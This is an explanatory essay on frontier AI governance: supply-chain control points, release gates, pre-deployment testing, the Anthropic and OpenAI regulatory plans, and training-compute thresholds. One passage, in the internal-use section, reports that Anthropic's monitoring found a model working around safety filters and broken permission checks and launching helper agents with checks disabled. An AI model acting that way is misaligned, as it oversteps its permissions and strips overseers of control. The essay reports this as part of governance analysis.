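# Release Gating, Pre-Deployment Testing and Compute Controls for Frontier AI Models

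## The path from chips to users and the points of control along it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can train one, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Upstream control means control over the chips, the training or the company that does the training, before a model reaches the organisations and people who use it. Whether such control can work depends on who holds the model at each point, what they can see and what they can stop.

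The word "upstream" comes from the study of supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work depends on. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It describes the result as a network rather than a line, because the same firm may rent out data centres, train models and sell applications. No organisation holds the whole chain, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also notes. But a single model follows a fairly definite route. A convenient example is the model that Anthropic, an American developer, released on 9 June 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

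### Chips and data centres

The early steps are much the same for any frontier model. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips with them, and NVIDIA in the United States designs many of the chips that developers want. These firms know what they sell and to whom, but they cannot tell from an order what the buyer will train. They can refuse a sale, and a government can forbid one through export controls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, counts the small number of suppliers as an advantage because authorities can track new chips more easily and have fewer factories to watch. After the sale, the supplier has little control over the chips unless the hardware has built-in monitoring, which is still largely at the research stage.

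The chips go into data centres. Some developers run their own, and others rent capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that a cloud company can probably tell from its existing billing and maintenance records whether a large customer is training a model or running a finished one. It can also estimate how many arithmetic operations the job has used. It cannot check what the customer's code does or what data the model learns from without looking at them directly. The company can close an account and halt everything the customer runs there, but at the time of the study it could not single out one dangerous model without inspecting the customer's code or data.

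The paper compares these operators to banks, which must verify their customers' identities and ask about suspicious payments. The comparison is weaker when a developer spreads its training over several providers, because each sees only part of it and they would have to pool their records in a common format. It is also weaker when a developer owns its data centre, because there is no outside provider to check it. The paper proposes the same duties for such owners, which would close the legal loophole but leave the company monitoring itself.

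### Training

A model is software that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The developer sets these numbers through training, which means running the model on examples while an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of repetitions, the developer has, in effect, an enormous file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of that file, the software to run it and enough chips can use the model. Using a trained model is called inference.

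Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the models and their tests. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but which the developer has not yet shaped into an assistant.

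Developers shape a model's behaviour in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. This refusal behaviour is stored in the weights themselves, which matters once the weights leave the developer's control.

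The developer controls training throughout. It chooses the data, saves and tests snapshots of the model along the way, and can change or abandon the run at any time. Even so, new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and developers have to find them by testing because they cannot identify them simply by inspecting the weights. Outsiders see only what the company publishes. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose this model's parameter count or architecture and disclosed little about its training.

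### Internal use and release

Developers often use a new model internally before anyone outside the company has access to it. Anthropic's system card describes internal uses of Mythos 5, including translating the prompts for a safety evaluation and adding a feature to the company's coding product. The developer alone decides on such use and is normally the only one monitoring it. When Anthropic monitored a later version, Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The public knows about these cases because Anthropic chose to report them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts internal use among the parts of AI development that outsiders understand least.

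The next step is release, which can take several forms. A developer can offer a model only through its own app, or open an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. It can also let customers adjust the model on its servers, or publish the weights for download, with or without the training code and data. Anthropic released one set of weights in two ways. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with some of these filters lifted, went only to a small group of vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests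 frontier models, examined the model and its safeguards beforehand, but Anthropic made the decision to launch.

### Fine-tuning, deployment and use

Training can continue after release. Fine-tuning a finished model on legal documents or a minority language, for example, makes it better at that work for a small fraction of the original training cost. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service runs the job on servers it controls and can refuse a customer, but it may never know about fine-tuning done by a customer who has downloaded the weights.

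A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own products or operations. It connects the model to its records and tools, and may add filters. It knows things the developer does not, such as who the users are, which rules apply to them and what will happen if an action the model proposes is carried out. It can block a particular action, require a person to sign off on it, or switch the system off. It cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, and its system inherits any flaws in them.

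A developer can still monitor how a deployer's customers use its model when the model runs on a service the developer supervises. Anthropic stores all traffic for its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, to spot attacks that a customer spreads over many requests. The user, at the end of the chain, sees only the conversation. Users decide what to ask and whether to act on the answer, but they have no control over what anyone else does with the same model.

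### Why a company can withdraw access but not a download

Most people use frontier models through a company's servers and never receive the weights. The company can therefore tighten a filter for every user at once, suspend one account, or shut down the whole service. In June 2026, after a US export directive, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users without having to track down copies of the weights. It began restoring access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

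An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the weights down, which deters casual users, but determined users can keep a private copy or find one elsewhere. A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Filters that run on the developer's servers are not included in the download, and a short course of fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo the model's trained refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and no one can reverse a release.

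Many users value this permanence. They can study the model, adapt it cheaply, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and rely on it without worrying that a company or government will cut them off. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk.

Withdrawing a served model stops future requests but cannot take back answers that people already have. Those answers can be used to train another model, a technique called distillation, which copies some of the first model's abilities at low cost. Withdrawal also cannot stop someone who has stolen the weights from using them, just as it cannot stop someone who downloaded them legally. The developer can therefore cut off use of the model's abilities only as long as the weights, and to some extent the outputs, are kept secure.

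### Four upstream instruments and one downstream

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, identifies a family of proposals that place control with the developer or above it. Four instruments recur in them:

- Pre-deployment testing measures a model's dangerous abilities, and the strength of its safeguards, before the developer makes it available.
- A release gate is a decision point at which the model stays back until it meets set conditions.
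- Disclosure duties oblige a developer to tell a government or the public about its models, its tests and its safety rules.
- Compute controls restrict or monitor access to the chips and data centres that training needs.

Organizations that use a model can set their own controls downstream. A hospital, for example, might require a doctor to approve any prescription change a model proposes before it takes effect, whichever company made the model. A developer such as Anthropic can't make this check because it doesn't know whether the dose suits the patient. The hospital, however, can't find out whether the model could help someone design a virus.

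*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) required disclosure at several points in the chain. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order also started work on rules that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

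Until the department wrote better criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a little under 12 days. The order required reporting but did not make anyone wait for permission.

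California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required more. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and would have required safety tests for them, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and be able to shut down their models, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Both provisions applied to models that the developer directly controlled, which was a sensible limit because developers can't shut down copies that other people control. The bill would also have put duties on the companies that supplied the computing power and created a state board to oversee the development of the large models it covered.

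American policy has changed direction several times since these ideas appeared. In 2023 OpenAI openly called for the licensing of powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS. President Biden's order that October imposed reporting duties instead. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection is an argument for control further downstream. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. California and New York passed narrower laws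 that year, which rely mainly on disclosure and contain no shutdown duty. In 2026 the federal government turned to reviewing releases itself. A June order invited developers to give it 30 days' access before launch but forbade agencies to require a licence, as Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, the export directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service.

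## The argument for controlling capability at the developer

Testing, release gates, disclosure duties and compute controls work in different ways, but the people who propose them mostly rely on the same argument. It has five premises:

1. Some capabilities of AI models can cause severe harm that nobody can reverse.
2. The developer can detect such a capability before anyone else.
3. Only a few companies can produce a model that has it.
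4. Release is hard to undo.
5. Users and markets lack the information or the incentive to prevent the harm.

If all five claims are true, someone should check a model while the developer still controls every copy. The argument doesn't specify who should do this, and the two leading American developers gave different answers in June 2026.

### How well the premises hold

The most concrete evidence of severe harm comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's policy proposals, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use such flaws against hospitals or the electricity grid. However, this best-documented danger is also the easiest to repair, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws. A biological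 weapon could do more harm, because a virus keeps spreading and changing without further help from the attacker. But that danger is less well documented, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 only that biological risks might soon follow.

The developer detects dangers first because it can test a model during training, when outsiders have access only if the developer grants it. Even Wang, who wants deployers to make the final decision on particular actions, accepts that developers may prevent some irresponsible releases that customers could not detect in time. But users keep finding abilities that developers missed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes Amodei as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

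*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's proposals, puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. An authority could follow that many closely. The number may grow, because rivals commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years (Anderljung et al., 2023).

Meta's experience with its LLaMA model in 2023 shows how hard it can be to undo a release. The company gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. The premise that a release is hard to undo is weaker for a model such as Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off.

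The last premise depends on who is harmed. People who fall ill from an engineered virus, or whose hospital loses its computers, had no part in the sale of the model that made the attack possible. The customer who planned the attack does not want to prevent it, and honest customers cannot inspect a closed model for dangers that do not affect their own work. Deployers have good reason to avoid accidents in their own operations, so the premise is more convincing for deliberate misuse than for accidents.

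### Who should decide

People often conflate three conclusions from this argument: that the developer should decide whether to release a model, that an outside evaluator should, and that the state should. All three hold only if the harm would be severe and the release hard to undo, because otherwise correcting mistakes afterwards would be enough. They also require that users and markets be unable to prevent the harm, because otherwise control could be left to them.

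The case for control at the developer depends most on early detection. The company knows the model best and can act before anyone outside has used it. But the case also assumes, though the list omits it, that the company will hold back an expensive product. The premise about markets counts against that assumption, because a developer earns money by releasing models and, like its customers, loses little when other people get hurt. And if five developers each decide for themselves, the least careful one determines when a dangerous capability reaches the public.

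An outside evaluator has no sales to lose by delaying a release. If the evaluator decides whether a model is released, recognising the danger does not depend on the developer alone, though the developer must still give the evaluator access early enough. The evaluator also needs skill, time and independence, all of which are scarce. Anthropic (2026), whose *Advanced AI Framework* would make outside evaluation compulsory, concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. An evaluator also cannot stop a release unless a contract or a law gives it that power.

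State control of releases depends heavily on there being few developers. An agency can supervise five, but it would struggle with hundreds, and banning one model would achieve little if many other firms could build its equal. The state can leave the testing to others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a regulator that authorises release based on independent tests and can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the results are poor.

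Controlling capability at the developer does require a competent and restrained state. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that an agency with power over releases would fall under industry influence and punish companies the government dislikes. Londoño nonetheless considers formal approval, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), less bad than the informal pressure the White House applied in June 2026, because in a formal process the government has to follow known rules and let companies challenge its decisions.

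### From disclosure to a power to block

In 2023 the argument was mostly about future models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early academic statement of it, had 24 authors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote that the models then in use did not appear able to threaten public safety on a large scale, but that it would be prudent to assume the next generation could. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, even after release, when users fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. Users can also find prompts that get round safeguards. Models spread through publication, imitation and theft, sometimes to criminals and hostile governments. Rules for sensitive sectors such as policing or infrastructure would not reach these groups, so the paper argues for intervening earlier.

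Its central proposal is that test results should determine how a model is released. If testers found a severe risk very unlikely, the developer could release the model without special restrictions. If they remained unsure, the developer would keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely, for perhaps 12 months. A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If nobody could reliably contain the risk, the developer would withhold the model and consider deleting it.

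The paper considers several ways to enforce this, from voluntary certification to fines and licences. It supports licences only for the riskiest work, and only where weaker measures look inadequate, because licensing the models of 2023 might have imposed burdens disproportionate to their danger. It adds that a licence to deploy may come too late, since thieves can steal a model before release and the developer can use it internally. A licence to develop could require good security before training starts. The paper also lists risks, including governments abusing their power and the few licensed companies dominating the market. It says that if millions of people could one day afford to train such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating their use.

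Until 2026, Anthropic asked for much less than this. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, explains why. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might come to help with biological weapons or behave dangerously by itself, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules. Amodei writes that under a rigid list of requirements, those that turn out to matter little are very likely to take up 95% of the compliance work. A law is also harder to revise than a company's own rules.

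Anthropic therefore backed disclosure alone. Developers would publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and lawmakers could later use this evidence to write narrower, better-aimed rules. Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei admits that these measures were never enough, but they seemed to be all that was politically possible.

The abilities of Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time for binding rules. He now wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. He also wrote that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted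 that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

### Two plans for federal law

The *Advanced AI Framework* turns Amodei's position into a list of legal duties and adds measures to help society withstand an attack. It applies to companies that use more than 10^25 floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FLOP threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so it would cover smaller models. The financial test would exempt small firms, including any that trained a dangerous model cheaply. A government agency would review these criteria every year, and Anthropic expects that a measure of capability may eventually have to replace the FLOP threshold.

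The duties focus on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Khan points out that there is still no accepted way to measure loss of control or the automation of AI research. Amodei held back in 2023 because nobody knew how to test for the risks, and that reason still applies to these two.

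Each developer would publish a safety framework setting out how it evaluates risks and decides on releases, and would certify every year that it had complied. It would publish a system card when it released a substantially more capable model, or a comparable one with much weaker safeguards. Every six months it would publish a report on its overall risks, including those from any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it sells. It would have 15 days to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. It would have to protect its models' weights from hackers and its own staff, and let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

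Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start working with at least one independent evaluator that has no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the full risk report, test the most capable models, question the company, and then publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the company's main conclusions. Companies might look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

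The government agency could step in if a developer failed to complete the required reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or got too little time or access. It could also step in if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, ban it from deploying further models until it fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

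Anthropic offers several ways to limit this power and leaves lawmakers to choose among them. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for each remedy, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe seemed imminent. They could require it to hold all equally capable models to the same standards, and give developers a fast way to appeal. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. The developer and the evaluator would then judge the danger, and the state would only enforce their judgement.

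The framework is also less strict than aircraft certification, despite Amodei's comparison with aircraft. It requires a developer to engage an evaluator regularly, but it does not require the evaluation to be finished before a new model goes on sale. A developer could release a model and face a ban later, whereas an aircraft maker has to wait for its certificate.

OpenAI's own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days earlier, would require the government to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would do this once it had enough experts and equipment. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and publish the findings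 with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also wants yearly audits by outside firms and regular checks on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Its plan would override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress first passes a law at least as strong as its own proposal.

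OpenAI argues that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, but under its plan each company would still decide when to release its own models. Khan sees the evaluation as more like a well-funded government test team with a disclosure rule than a gate. Khan credits the design with avoiding a single government censor between a company and the public. For most risks, publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough to make a developer careful. For a catastrophe, they are a poor substitute for a veto because no court can undo the damage. The deadline rule makes this worse by removing the check just when CAISI has more models than it can handle. Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission.

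### What aircraft and drug approval rely on

Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly made. The United States regulates aircraft and drugs through what *Certified Safe* (2024) calls approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has seen test results that demonstrate its safety and given explicit permission. Aircraft makers take a new design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies it before production. Drug companies test a compound on animals and then on people, and FDA reviewers take six to ten months to reach a decision. Both agencies keep monitoring products after approving them.

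A regulator's power to refuse approval changes how companies behave well before it makes a decision. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, so companies run more tests and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A company with other products on the way also has reason to keep the regulator's trust. Frontier developers are in much the same position because they depend on a steady stream of new models. CAISI would lose most of this influence under OpenAI's plan, because a developer could ignore its advice and still release a model.

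But approval works for drugs because regulators know what they are approving and much of what can go wrong. Each drug is a particular molecule intended for patients with a particular disease. Researchers have studied common dangers such as liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely they are. Trials are also hard to hide, because a company must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people. Similarly, aviation engineers check aircraft software against precisely defined requirements, using a standard that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes as the product of decades of expert consensus. Airlines and authorities also have to report safety incidents and share what they learn, a practice that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents as a model for AI.

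A frontier model is hard to define as a product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different filters, and a customer can extend either one by connecting new tools. A regulator would have to decide whether it was approving the weights or the whole service, and which changes required a new approval. A general-purpose model also has no defined use. People can ask it almost anything, so no one can test every request. There is also less agreement about what counts as failure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* argues that what to measure in AI is more contested than the outcome of a drug trial or the standard for a safe aircraft.

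Accident data may be the hardest part of aviation safety to copy. Developers can report incidents and near misses, which should improve the tests. But aviation learned a great deal from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. The argument for control at the developer concerns harms so large that society cannot wait for several of them before writing good rules.

Frontier AI better meets other conditions for approval regulation. Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work best in industries dominated by a few firms. Developers do much of their testing in private, but laws and institutions helped make drug companies' trials visible, and a law could do the same for AI testing. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier AI, though better tests and experience with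 other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between aviation's own standards and machine learning. The standards call for engineers to document and complete each phase in order, but neural networks are produced through repeated rounds of data collection and training. The paper also cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient for every level of risk.

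Speed is another difficulty. Amodei complains in his essay that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he calls for reform to prevent a backlog of medicines discovered with AI. Frontier models would be obsolete long before such a process ended. An AI regulator would need tests that take weeks, and these are easier to design for some dangers than for others. Testers can give a model a piece of software and see whether it finds and exploits a flaw. They have no comparable test for whether the model would escape its developer's control, so the public would learn much less from a certificate covering that risk.

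## Training compute as the trigger for regulation

A law on frontier models has to define which models or companies it covers, preferably before the models finish training. Most such laws so far have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10^26, according to the National Law Review. Biden's reporting order used the same figure.

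Compute suits lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts. By then it has to have chosen the model's size, collected the data and reserved the chips. The EU law relies on this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most startups without anyone having to examine them.

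For years, training compute was also a fair guide to capability. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its training compute grows. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that rules based on training compute made sense when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations.

### How to estimate the number

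The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Running the model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

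6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

When a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, the formula should count only those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 37 billion parameters and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Outsiders can easily make such mistakes now that companies such as Anthropic keep their models' size and design secret.

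A cloud company can estimate a job's compute without knowing anything about the model. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the length of the job. For example, 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about ten weeks to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The 6ND formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes further compute because the model produces large numbers of attempted answers and then learns from them. A forum commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* guessed that for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining. If so, the formula would miss nearly half the total.

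California's definition of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU law's explanatory text also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under the two laws.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time it takes for the compute behind a given ability to fall tenfold is

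t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

or a little over 15 months. After two years the compute would have fallen 36-fold. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 2.8 × 10^24, well under even the EU threshold.

Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025. If the sixfold rate held, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP on that day would need only 10^25 by about January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

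The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). California therefore needs a new statute to change its threshold, and each year of delay would leave the threshold out of date by another factor of six. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law.

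The sixfold figure is an average, and smaller developers may gain less. Many new techniques help only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the progress is like this, abilities will reach small training runs more slowly than calculated.

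A threshold can also come to cover too many models. As chips improve and investment grows, more developers will train models above 10^26 FLOP, and *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, warns that the law could spread beyond the leading companies it was written for. The law can cover ordinary models from well-funded companies while still missing dangerous ones trained with less compute. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the dangerous ones.

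### Most Claude models of 2026 were below 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the clearest evidence yet that compute thresholds are ageing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish announced the same thing that day and confirmed that the count included reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had been much higher.

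California's law may still cover Anthropic. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or has begun to train, even one model above the threshold. The word "most" doesn't rule out such a model. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable models, having used more compute.

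But California's law also imposes duties for individual models, such as publishing a report at release, and these do not apply to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic may publish the same information anyway. A competitor with equally efficient methods that never trained a model above that threshold would not count as a frontier developer, however capable its models or high its revenue, so the threshold would miss a company it is meant to cover.

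The consequences for the EU law are less clear, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may still be far above the law's threshold of 10^25. Anthropic said many of its models used considerably less than 10^26 but gave no figures for individual models. The disclosure also suggests that regulators should get compute figures from developers, since even well-informed outsiders overestimated how much compute was used.

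Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need chips to test ideas that reduce the compute needed for the final training run, but those experiments count towards the finished model's total only if they form part of its training. A company can therefore have an enormous amount of compute and still train each model below the threshold. This is one reason to look at a company's total resources as well as its individual models.

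### What training compute leaves out

The disclosure gives new support to Sara Hooker's 2024 argument that compute thresholds were short-sighted. As Ansari summarises it, the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and a model trained with more compute isn't always riskier. Risk also depends heavily on what people do with a model after training.

Reinforcement learning is one source of this instability. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them at about the time developers began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. The fourth, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning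 had not focused on that kind of task. Extra compute may therefore improve one ability a lot and another very little. This is still a limited objection to California's law, which counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

A bigger gap is that none of the thresholds Ansari surveys counts compute used at inference, when people use the finished model. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and a checker picks the best. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

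Inference compute would be difficult to add to a training-compute threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning from Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^17 operations, or roughly one part in 47 million of its training compute. One user's difficult request would be negligible compared with thresholds like the current ones, and the developer can't know before release how long people will let the model run.

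A modest model can also do much more with added software, such as a memory, a web browser and a program that keeps prompting it to take the next step. Ansari reports that, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, developers can stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models or enlarging one they already have. How well these methods work depends partly on the legal definition, because a law is harder to avoid if it counts the original model's training compute as well as the compute used for later changes.

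Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests and other evidence should then determine what a developer has to do. Ansari, who wants more regulation of inference, also considers training compute useful for this purpose.

The reply is persuasive, but it implies that the threshold should be low and that the duties it triggers should be light until tests give a reason for more. Flagging a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing, but if the filter misses a dangerous one, nobody may look at it until people are using it. The EU figure works better as a first filter than California's. Even a low general threshold would miss the small specialised models Newsom worried about, so some of them may need a lower threshold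 of their own, as biological models had under Biden's order.

The EU law also provides for models that its compute threshold misclassifies. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. California's law has no such exceptions for individual models.

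### Measured capability

A law could instead apply to any model that reaches a certain level of ability. This would track the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, and more efficient training would not weaken it. But nobody can measure a model's ability until it exists, so the law could not impose duties before training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

Tests also stop distinguishing the best models as scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, traces scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. A legal threshold of 90% would have looked demanding in 2020, but by 2025 it would have covered many ordinary models, and no higher threshold on the same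 test could have separated them from frontier models.

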